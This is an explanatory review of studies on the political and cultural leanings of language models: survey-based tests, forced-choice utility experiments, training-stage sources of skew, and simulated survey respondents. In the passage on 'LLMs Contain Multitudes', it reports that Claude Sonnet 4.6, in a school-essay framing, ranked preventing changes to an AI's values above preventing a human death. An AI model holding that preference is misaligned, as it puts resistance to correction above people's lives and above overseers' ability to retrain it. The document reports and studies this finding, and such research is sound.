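People's opinions on different questions are often correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested whether models' answers are correlated in the same way. He repeatedly asked four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey, each time in one long conversation, and treated each conversation as one respondent. He then calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions and measured how far each model's whole table of correlations was from the human one.

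When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, its average answers were about as close to Americans' as one Western country's are to another's. The correlations between its answers were much further from Americans', at a distance of 1.62. The largest distance between two countries in the study was 0.95, between the United States and Iran. Mistral's correlations were also stronger overall than people's, possibly because its earlier answers were still in the conversation and it kept later ones consistent with them.

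How the program picked tokens also mattered. In the same test, Mistral's average squared difference from Americans' answers was 0.022 with sampling but 0.188 when the program always took the most likely token, a larger difference than the one between Iranians' and Americans' answers.

Khan and colleagues tested whether a model's resemblance to a culture on a few topics predicts its resemblance on others. They used a survey that scores countries on six dimensions, including individualism, attitudes to uncertainty, and long-term thinking. Five models each answered it as a typical person from each of 13 countries. An algorithm then grouped the countries using all six dimensions, and again using every smaller set of dimensions. Groups based on only a few dimensions matched the six-dimension groups hardly better than chance.

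The same thing happened with the real survey data, so it isn't peculiar to models. The six dimensions are meant to measure different things, and knowing that a country is individualist is little help in predicting its attitude to risk. The result is a good reason not to call a model or a person "Western" based on one or two topics.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether prompts could make models answer like people from a particular country, using the 180 opinion questions and 15 countries. One prompt told the model to answer as a typical person from a named country, and an automatic optimizer built another from examples of real answers. With the first prompt, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from each other, and the optimized prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. They conclude that people in other countries are a better guide to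 a nation's views than a model told to imitate that nation.

That comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because a model picks one option per question, while the human figures are national averages, which lie close together even when individuals differ widely. A single Brazilian's answers would probably also be further from Brazil's average than Mexico's average is. The ratio of 6.14 also looks too large. If countries differ by something like 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, that ratio would put the models about 0.7 away from people on a typical question, which is more than the distance from the middle of the scale to either end.

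Durmus and colleagues had found that naming a country made a model's answers most similar to that country's. Both findings can hold, because the answers of a model told to be Russian can be closer to Russia's than to any other country's and still be further from Russia's than Germany's are.

### Essays and job applications

When Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass statements with the usual options but didn't insist on a choice, four of the models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one for about three quarters of the statements. In a sample of the invalid replies, 63% argued for both sides and only 6% refused outright. Researchers usually respond by ordering the model to pick an option. Adding that the user would otherwise lose their job got more valid answers from one version of GPT-3.5 but made the Llama 2 models stop complying, while GPT-4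 mostly didn't comply whatever the wording. If a model normally argues for both sides, the side it picks when ordered to is weak evidence of what its users will read.

Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write about each statement in formats such as blog posts and opinion pieces. For 19 statements, GPT-3.5 usually agreed in the multiple-choice test but usually disagreed in its own prose. Mistral did the same for 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. This suggests that the format affects how readily a model agrees, whatever the subject. The format still affected the political result, since about two thirds of the changes on economic statements moved the model to the right. The essay prompts also demanded a clear stance, so even this test didn't show what the models would write without that demand.

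Khan and colleagues looked for cultural preferences in a task that never mentions values. They took cover letters for technology jobs and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in two contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. This gave 100 pairs for each of their six cultural dimensions. The five models then said which letter they preferred, and the researchers varied how they asked:

- rating the two letters against each other or one at a time
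- giving reasons before the rating or giving none
- using a scale with four, five or six points
- acting as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach

Fourteen of the 24 combinations of a change and a dimension produced a statistically significant shift. Asking for reasons had an especially large effect on the preference between long-term and short-term thinking.

Some of these shifts may be reasonable. Khan and colleagues consider the three roles interchangeable for this purpose, but only their hiring manager worked for "an organization focused on improvement and progress". Changing the role had its largest effects on long-term thinking and attitudes to uncertainty, and such an employer might well have preferences about both. The number of points on a scale significantly affected five of the six dimensions, and those shifts have no similar justification.

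### Choosing between lives

The strongest case for treating models' preferences as real comes from forced-choice experiments. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of possible states of the world, answering only "A" or "B". The 500 states included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks A counts as indifferent.

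They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, with an average μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. If one set of utilities predicts nearly all of a model's choices, the choices are coherent. Larger models were more coherent, and the largest had less than a 1% chance of preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Their preferences also appeared in free text. When asked an open question, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

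The best-known result concerns human lives. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people saved in each country and fitted a curve,

utility of N lives = a × ln N + b

Comparing two such curves shows how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives.

An exchange rate like this can be large even when the preference is slight. If two countries have the same a, the rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b) / a. With a difference of 0.46, the rate is 1.6 lives to one if a is 1, and 10 to one if a is 0.2. So a high rate may mean that the model's answers strongly favour one nationality, or that they change little with the number of people saved.

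Khan and colleagues suspected that the ranking depended on denying the model a neutral option. For every pair of the same 11 countries, they asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one with saving a person from the other. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose "no preference" every time, so all 11 countries had identical scores.

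GPT-4o shows a tendency when it must pick one nationality, but no sign of it when it can treat people equally. This limits what the original finding means, but it doesn't show that the forced choices were random, since something in the model made them lean consistently. Mazeika and colleagues had already said that the model might deny any preference if asked directly, and a person can also sincerely say that all lives are equal and still show a pattern when made to choose. Khan and colleagues also changed the original procedure by averaging ratings of single lives instead of fitting curves to different numbers of lives.

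The size of such preferences also depends on what the model is writing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between 50 outcomes, with the choices presented either on their own or as part of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. However, the overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. This is partly because the list ranged from nuclear war to curing Alzheimer's disease, and nuclear war is unattractive in every context.

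Finer comparisons were much less steady. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Noise explains some of this gap, because comparing the highest and lowest of five estimates exaggerates the difference. In a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other three contexts. A safety test that used only one of these contexts could have been alarming or reassuring, depending on which one it used.

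If a preference worked like a human motive, a model might also try harder when something it favours is at stake. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first had each model choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or religions. The rankings were coherent and predicted about 94% of the choices not used to build them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

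Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges were themselves language models, but they could detect differences in quality, since they preferred entries written after an appeal to try hard over ordinary ones 76.8% of the time. Entries that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached, so the stakes could affect the writing, but the order in which a model ranked nationalities or policies had no detectable effect. These results concern the quality of written work, and a model might still act on the same ranking when deciding whom to help.

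### Direction and exact position

Errors of this size affect a model's exact position more than the direction of its lean. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the cultural map were in the self-expression half when the tone was neutral, and the friendly and combative tones on average pushed them further into it. Mistral 7B moved most, by 2.4 units, but its horizontal score was 3.66, so it would have stayed in that half even if the whole shift had been towards the survival end. Its vertical score was 1.7 units more traditional than GPT-4o's, however, and because this gap is smaller than the shift caused by a change of tone, calling GPT-4o the more secular of the two would be risky.

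Similarly, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the political lean Rozado reported was in the same direction across different tests. Many such tests are multiple-choice, so their agreement can't rule out an error caused by that format. Most models' answers also moved to the right when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. There is good evidence that most models lean left and towards self-expression values when the person asking gives no such information. There is much less evidence for naming the country or party a particular model is closest to, or for ranking models whose scores differ only slightly.

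## Where in training the skew arises

A model's skew could come from the web text it learns first, the example answers that turn it into an assistant, the people or programs that compare its answers, or the principles its developer writes down. The best way to find out which is to change one of these, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's answers change. Only some studies do this. The rest look for similarities between a model and its training data, or compare models before and after several things changed at once.

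### The text that models learn first

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the public training data of three models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They left out code, mathematics and non-English text, and had two language models label each remaining document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
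|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pre-training of Olmo 3 on selected text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pre-training Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Preference training of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

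Every collection had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, though more than 93% of each sample was neutral. The real imbalance may be larger, because when the classifier was tested on news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

These figures don't support the idea that developers favour educated or liberal writers when they filter web text for quality. Dolmino 3 is more heavily filtered than Dolma 3 but slightly less left-leaning, and the two least curated collections, RefinedWeb and the Pile, have the largest imbalances of the four pre-training sets. However, Ceron and colleagues compared finished collections rather than filtering the same text in several ways and training a model on each version. They also removed non-English text before counting, so their figures don't measure how much writing from other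 countries a collection lacks. That lack may matter more than the balance between left and right for how closely a model resembles Americans.

Across eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection, the balance of training documents for and against correlated with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting guides, at 0.88 on average. Before post-training, Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as its training data, with a correlation of 0.92.

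A base model learns only from its training text, so any stable lean must come from that text somehow. The correlation doesn't show that the lean comes from the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. Each correlation rests on only eight points, and the pre-training collections' own stances correlate at 0.96 with each other, so a model's stances would probably resemble those of a collection it was not trained on. Ceron and colleagues call the link associative, not causal.

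### Before and after post-training

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine models at different stages of training. Two were the base models Llama 2 and Mistral, and the rest were assistants built on them, some only partly trained. They used the 245 questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection that had answers from each of seven countries. For each country, they subtracted each model's match with that country from its match with the United States.

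Before post-training, Llama 2 matched Americans better than Jordanians by 0.3 percentage points and better than Chinese people by 1.4. Post-training widened those gaps to 4.5 and 3.1 points. Llama 2 also went from matching Nigerians better than Americans, by 2.5 points, to matching Americans better, by 3.5 points. Every model tested made this switch from Nigerians to Americans. The comparisons with Germany and Australia hardly changed.

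These models date from 2023, and the reversal may be partly an artifact. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models tend to spread their answers evenly over the options, so a base model will match Nigerians better if Nigerians are more evenly divided than Americans. Some of the reversal would then come from losing a coincidental match. Ryan and colleagues also used models that others had already trained, so they could see that post-training as a whole made a difference but couldn't test which part was responsible.

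This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Durmus and colleagues, who reported in a footnote that the amount of preference training had no strong effect on whose opinions an Anthropic model resembled. They were surprised, because previous work had found that the amount could greatly change models' scores on tests of personality and political preference. The footnote gives no figures, and they might not have counted a shift of a few points, like Llama 2's, as strong.

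The two results could also both be right. Ryan and colleagues compared base models with finished assistants, while Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of preference training. If most of the change happens during fine-tuning on examples, or very early in preference training, then more preference training would add little. Another test by Ryan and colleagues fits this explanation, though it measured ability rather than opinion. Models read transcripts of a word-guessing game and had to work out the secret word. Fine-tuning on examples raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. Preference training changed accuracy much less.

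### Who writes the example answers

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained the models themselves so they could track how the answers changed during training. They started with 8,100 prompts that people had written for chatbots and selected 550 questions that call for a value judgement, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, religion and the death penalty.

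The researchers saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. Each checkpoint wrote five answers to every question, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%. The drift is the change in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a stage of training. A drift of 0.10 towards support means roughly that another 10% of answers are supportive.

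The researchers fine-tuned two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 base models on each of two popular datasets in which another language model wrote the example answers. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers generated by text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that Santurkar and colleagues had found closest to liberal Americans.

Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its neutral answers on immigration by 0.38, and they came close to their peak within the first 9% of training. Training it on Alpaca raised neutral answers by only 0.01 and supportive answers by 0.15. The datasets differ in the same way. Neutral conversations made up 72.3% of the WildChat conversations related to the 11 topics, whereas 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers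 started with the same base model and changed the examples.

However, the drift isn't necessarily political. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were refusals and the rest were balanced answers. A model trained on WildChat may therefore have learned mainly to avoid the question. A model that learns from Alpaca to support whatever it is asked about will support abortion and gender equality, but also religion and the death penalty. Bhatia and colleagues link this to a general bias towards agreeable answers in generated training data.

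Fine-tuning can change a model's political answers even when the examples aren't about politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but they usually moved in similar ways, without clearly leaning to either side. So a developer who removed every political example from the data might still change a model's politics, without being able to predict how.

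### When preferred and rejected answers agree

Bhatia and colleagues next gave their fine-tuned models preference training on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They report that the models' stances changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take almost the same position and differ mostly in style, such as length and tone.

A formula explains why this matters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that preference training with a reward model approximates:

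new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model starts out supporting a policy in 90% of its answers and opposing it in 10%, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the reward model gives both kinds of answer the same score, the split stays at 90 to 10 however long training lasts. If it scores opposition higher, and β times the difference in scores is 1, the odds fall to 9/e, or about 3.3 to 1, so the model still supports the policy in about 77% of its answers.

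This also limits what we can infer about preference data from Ceron and colleagues' count. Left-leaning documents may outnumber right-leaning ones by more than four to one, but if the preferred and rejected answers lean left equally, the contrast between them doesn't push the model left or right.

Some of the changes with standard data that Bhatia and colleagues call "minimal" were larger than that word suggests. With UltraFeedback, support for climate action rose by 0.20 with one training algorithm and 0.27 with another. Support on immigration rose by as much as 0.18, which is more than the 0.15 change from fine-tuning on Alpaca that Bhatia and colleagues present as evidence that fine-tuning shapes values.

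The researchers also tested what preference training could do with a clearer signal. They had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one condition they marked the supportive answer as preferred, and in the other the opposing answer. They compared three algorithms. PPO trains a reward model and penalizes the language model for moving too far from its starting point. DPO learns directly from the comparisons, but also measures changes against the starting model. SimPO doesn't use the starting model, and it largely stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

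The table shows how much opposing answers increased when preference training favored them. The two versions of the smaller Llama model had the same preference training and differed only in the example answers they were trained on earlier.

| Topic | WildChat, then PPO | WildChat, then DPO | WildChat, then SimPO | Alpaca, then PPO | Alpaca, then DPO | Alpaca, then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
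| Abortion | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Immigration | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| Progressive economic and social policies | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Climate action | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO mostly preserves the values from fine-tuning, that DPO strengthens a stance the model already has but only partly reverses one, and that SimPO has modest effects. The WildChat results for PPO fit this, but other results don't. DPO raised opposition to abortion by 0.90, slightly more than it raised support in the other condition (0.84). SimPO raised support for abortion by 0.43. After training on Alpaca, PPO increased opposition more than DPO did on 8 of the 11 topics. The paper prints the same drift figures for both models trained on Alpaca, one of which is a Qwen model. This is probably an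 error, so the Alpaca results are evidence about only one of the two models.

DPO's larger drifts could also come partly from its learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model), which was 20 times higher than the rate for PPO and SimPO. Both rates are recommended settings, so the results are relevant to ordinary practice. Still, the experiment shows that preference training can change a model's stance a great deal when the preferred and rejected answers disagree.

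### The people who compare answers

The skew may come from the people who compared model responses, but developers have published little about them. OpenAI found InstructGPT's 40 labelers through Upwork and Scale AI, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Ryan and colleagues describe them as mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI collected the demographic details in a voluntary survey. Only 19 people answered the job satisfaction survey that Ouyang and colleagues sent with it, so the demographic figures may also cover only about half of the labelers.

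*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the labelers for an earlier OpenAI project had a range of nationalities but were more likely to be White and American. Anthropic's raters for the model that Durmus and colleagues tested were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. This match doesn't reveal much about their opinions, because the census doesn't ask about religion or political party.

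Ratings also combine the raters' own judgement with the developer's. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labelers detailed instructions for judging whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and revised the instructions as the project went on.

American raters can't fully explain the shift that Ryan and colleagues found. People compared the answers used to train Llama 2 Chat, but GPT-4 compared them for the other three finished assistants, which also moved towards American opinion. GPT-4 may have passed on preferences it had learned from people, and training on example answers may have caused the shift before the comparisons began.

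*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) tested the effect of raters directly by training otherwise similar models on ratings from different groups. The models' answers showed slightly more emotional awareness when the raters were liberal rather than conservative (a difference of 0.049) or White rather than Black (0.046), and were slightly less toxic when the raters were women rather than men (0.035). The choice of raters therefore matters, but the effects were small, and a difference in one quality didn't carry over to the other. The experiment measured tone, so it leaves open whether conservative raters would make a model's opinions more conservative.

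### What reward models favour

A reward model has to score answers that no rater saw, so it can have leanings that nobody chose. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gave seven open reward models the Pew questions from OpinionQA. Each model scored every option, and the study turned the scores into an answer distribution and measured how closely that distribution matched the opinions of American groups.

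The overall match depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income (0.91) and party (0.83) and almost zero for US citizenship (0.05). The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Telling a model which group to answer for made almost no difference.

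This is nearly the opposite of what happens with assistants, whose answers tend to be closest to those of educated people. One possible reason is the evenness problem that affects base models. If a reward model scores four options 0.1, 0.2, 0.0 and 0.1, converting the scores to probabilities gives about 25%, 28%, 23% and 25%. A reward model that barely distinguishes between the options will therefore look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. Elle also found a good match with people earning under $30,000, one of the groups that base models had seemed to represent because its answers were evenly divided. Most of the data is from late 2024, so newer reward models may differ.

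A clear bias in a reward model doesn't always reach the assistant trained with it. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model from Starling's training to score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. It ranked the United States above all but one of the other countries. Its ranking of about 20 countries closely matched Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But the finished Starling assistant ranked countries much as its base model did, not as the reward model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the bias wasn't passed on because questions like these rarely came up in preference training.

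Christian and colleagues found that reward models get some of their values from the language models they are built on. They had ten reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom.

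To test whether the starting model caused this, they trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The difference narrowed early in training, then levelled off. In their experiments, largely removing the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after that many. A Gemma and a Llama reward model that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also remained far apart, though their training method may have helped preserve the difference.

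This is the strongest experimental evidence here that values a model has before preference training can survive it. The Gemma and Llama models in the experiment had already been through their companies' post-training, so the experiment alone can't show that the difference began in pre-training. But Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the token probabilities of the original base models. The difference concerns love and freedom in one-word answers, and opinions on abortion or immigration may not be equally persistent.

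### Principles that developers write down

Anthropic also trains its Claude models with a written constitution. In this method, called Constitutional AI, a model does some of the work of human raters by judging answers against a list of principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can more easily understand and debate a model's values when they come from written principles than when they come from thousands of separate choices by crowdworkers.

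Somebody still has to choose the principles. *Living constitutions* (2026) traces those in Claude's 2023 constitution to sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for its Sparrow chatbot. Anthropic took individual items from these sources and adopted none of them whole, so even the parts with an international origin reflect what Anthropic chose. The current constitution relies less on fixed rules and more on broad values such as wisdom. Its primary author, the philosopher Amanda Askell, drew on the views of researchers who had worked with Claude.

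Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, compared Claude Sonnet 4 with 90 countries on 55 World Values Survey questions, chosen because countries disagree about them. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Pakistan and Libya were near the bottom, at 0.29 and 0.28. Without its system prompt, Claude refused more often but expressed the same values when it did answer, so those values seem to come from training rather than the prompt.

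Pourdavood suggests that a constitution written within the culture that already dominates the training data may reinforce that culture's biases. That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, because it has no version of Claude trained without the constitution or with a different one. OpenAI's models, which were trained without Claude's constitution, also landed near Protestant Europe and the English-speaking countries on the cultural map, so the constitution's principles can't be the only source of such a profile. The principles also didn't prevent it in the earlier Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested.

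In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and outside collaborators asked members of the public to propose principles for an AI system and vote on each other's proposals. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers used the votes to select principles, grouped and rewrote them by hand into a constitution, and trained a model on it. Pourdavood reports that this model showed less bias on several measures than one trained on the researchers' own constitution. Because it compares two constitutions, this work comes closer to an experiment on the principles themselves.

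This public was about 1,000 people, all in the United States. Pourdavood notes that Huang and colleagues acknowledged the sample was "not globally representative". The process could therefore correct for differences between Anthropic's staff and other Americans, but not between Americans and everyone else. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose also govern those who voted against them.

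## Silicon sampling and where simulated answers match real ones

A model whose default answers resemble those of secular, well-educated people has still learned from sermons, union newsletters and arguments on conservative forums. To predict this text, it had to learn how different kinds of people write and what they tend to believe. It may therefore be able to answer questions as many different kinds of people would, an ability that silicon sampling depends on.

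Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling using GPT-3, the base model that Santurkar and colleagues later tested as davinci. They argued that a model has many biases rather than one, and that a suitable description of a person selects the matching bias.

For example, suppose a 2016 election survey includes a 52-year-old white woman who is moderate, leans Republican, and goes to church. The researcher turns these facts into a first-person description ("I am 52 years old. I am female...") and ends the prompt with "In 2016, I voted for". If the model assigns a probability of 0.42 to words that mean Trump and 0.18 to words that mean Clinton, Trump gets 70% of the two candidates' combined probability. Because this is over half, the researcher records a vote for Trump and compares it with the vote the woman reported. Repeating this for everyone in the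 survey produces a silicon sample with the same mix of people as the real one.

Using a real survey's mix of people is meant to correct for who writes online. The predicted Republican vote is

Republican share = sum over types of people of (share of that type × probability that the type votes Republican)

where the survey supplies the shares and the model supplies the probabilities. Suppose Democrats wrote 70% of a model's political text and Republicans 30%, and the model has correctly learned that 5% of Democrats and 95% of Republicans vote Republican. With no identity to adopt, it might predict a Republican share of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 32%. If the survey has equal numbers of each, the prediction becomes 50%. The correction fails if the model is wrong about how Republicans vote, because changing the shares can't fix the probabilities.

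### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle and colleagues use the term algorithmic fidelity for how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model mirror those in human groups. They give four criteria:

- People can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
- People can infer the described person's background from the answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the description in form, tone and content.
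- The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

They set no numerical thresholds, and they say researchers should establish fidelity separately for each topic and population.

For the first two criteria, GPT-3 listed four words describing each American party while playing each of 2,107 survey respondents. Other people judged these lists alongside the respondents' own. They thought a human had written the list about equally often for both kinds (61.7% of the respondents' lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's). They correctly guessed the respondent's party less often from GPT-3's lists (52.8%) than from the respondents' own (60.1%), though random guessing would be right only 33% of the time.

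The best-known test used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. GPT-3 received up to ten facts about each respondent, including party, ideology, race, age and church attendance, and predicted their vote for president.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share in the survey | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Republican share according to GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
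| **GPT-3 and the respondent chose the same candidate** | | | |
| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents who lean to neither party | 59% | 62% | 53% |
| Liberals | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Moderates | 77% | 78% | 77% |
| Conservatives | 84% | 86% | 89% |
| White respondents | 82% | 85% | 89% |
| Black respondents | 97% | 96% | 94% |
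| Hispanic respondents | 86% | 90% | 83% |

These results are impressive for a model that had no training in this task, but the test is easy. GPT-3 was given each person's party, and strong Republicans and strong Democrats almost always vote for their own party. When Argyle and colleagues removed facts from the descriptions, party was more useful than ideology for predicting votes, and adding the person's state or interest in politics made the predictions slightly worse. Among independents, for whom party is no help, GPT-3 did little better than chance in 2020.

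High agreement can also mean that there was little to predict. GPT-3 matched the votes of 95% of liberals in 2016, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was only 0.25. Argyle and colleagues rightly warn that kappa is unreliable when nearly everyone votes the same way, but that uniformity also makes the 95% weak evidence of skill.

The totals are less reassuring than the individual matches. Between 2016 and 2020, the Republican share fell by 6.5 points in the survey but rose by 4 points in the silicon sample. GPT-3 matched the most individuals in 2020, the year its total was furthest off. Its training text ended in 2019, so it could not have learned about the campaign. Party membership also predicts how most people vote, but not which way the rest will move.

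In a broader test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven questions and had it predict the twelfth, leaving out each question in turn. They then measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated, on a scale from 0 to 1. The associations involving GPT-3's answers differed from the human ones by only 0.026 on average. This is better evidence than the votes because it covers many relationships, some of them weak. It doesn't show that GPT-3 gave the right answer for any particular person, and they didn't claim that it did.

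### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, did test whether a model could predict particular people's answers, when given much more information about them. They recruited 1,052 Americans for a two-hour spoken interview with an AI interviewer, which asked about their life stories and their views on current issues. They then put each person's whole transcript (6,491 words on average) into a model's prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and had it predict the person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

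The study is famous for an accuracy of 85%, but the simulations didn't get 85% of the answers right. People don't always repeat their own answers, so Park and colleagues had everyone retake the survey two weeks later and used that consistency as the standard:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the model gets right / share of answers the person repeats

Normalized accuracy is the share of a person's answers that a model predicts correctly, divided by the share that the person repeats when asked again. On average, the model predicted 68.85% of answers correctly and people repeated 81.25%, which gives a normalized accuracy of about 85%. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalized accuracy of 71%.

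The normalized accuracy ratio reasonably allows for people's inconsistency, but it makes poor predictions look better than they are. Random guessing would get 27% of the answers right but have a normalized accuracy of 33%. If the scale instead ran from 0 for guessing to 100 for people's own consistency, the interview simulations would score about 77.

Normalized accuracy can also exceed 100%. Someone who says yes four times out of five, at random, will repeat their answer only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always predicts yes for this person will be right 80% of the time, which is a normalized accuracy of 118% (0.8 / 0.68).

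In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. The last column of the table shows each accuracy divided by people's own consistency.

| What the model knew about the person | Correct answers | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
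| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| (The person, two weeks later) | 79.5% | 100% |

A model two years newer got almost the same share of answers right from the interviews, though on a slightly different set of questions. This suggests that the main limit is the information in the transcripts rather than the model's ability to use it. According to Park and colleagues, the answer to about one survey question in ten appears directly in the interview, and about four in ten can be inferred from it. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much shorter interviews also worked well, since randomly removing 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1%.

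The 2024 version concluded that interviews were more useful than survey answers, but the 2026 revision used a different comparison and found no difference between them. In 2024 the researchers gave the survey-based simulations no answers from the same category as the question being predicted, while in 2026 they withheld only the answers to the questions being asked.

The revision also shows that a demographic description does little to make a simulated respondent resemble a particular person. In a test with 200 participants, simulations given only demographic facts matched the real person's answers 61% of the time, but matched those of a generic simulation, given no information about the person, 75% of the time. Simulations given the interview and survey answers matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time.

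The extra information didn't help with games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. What people say about themselves for two hours evidently predicts their survey answers better than it predicts what they do with money.

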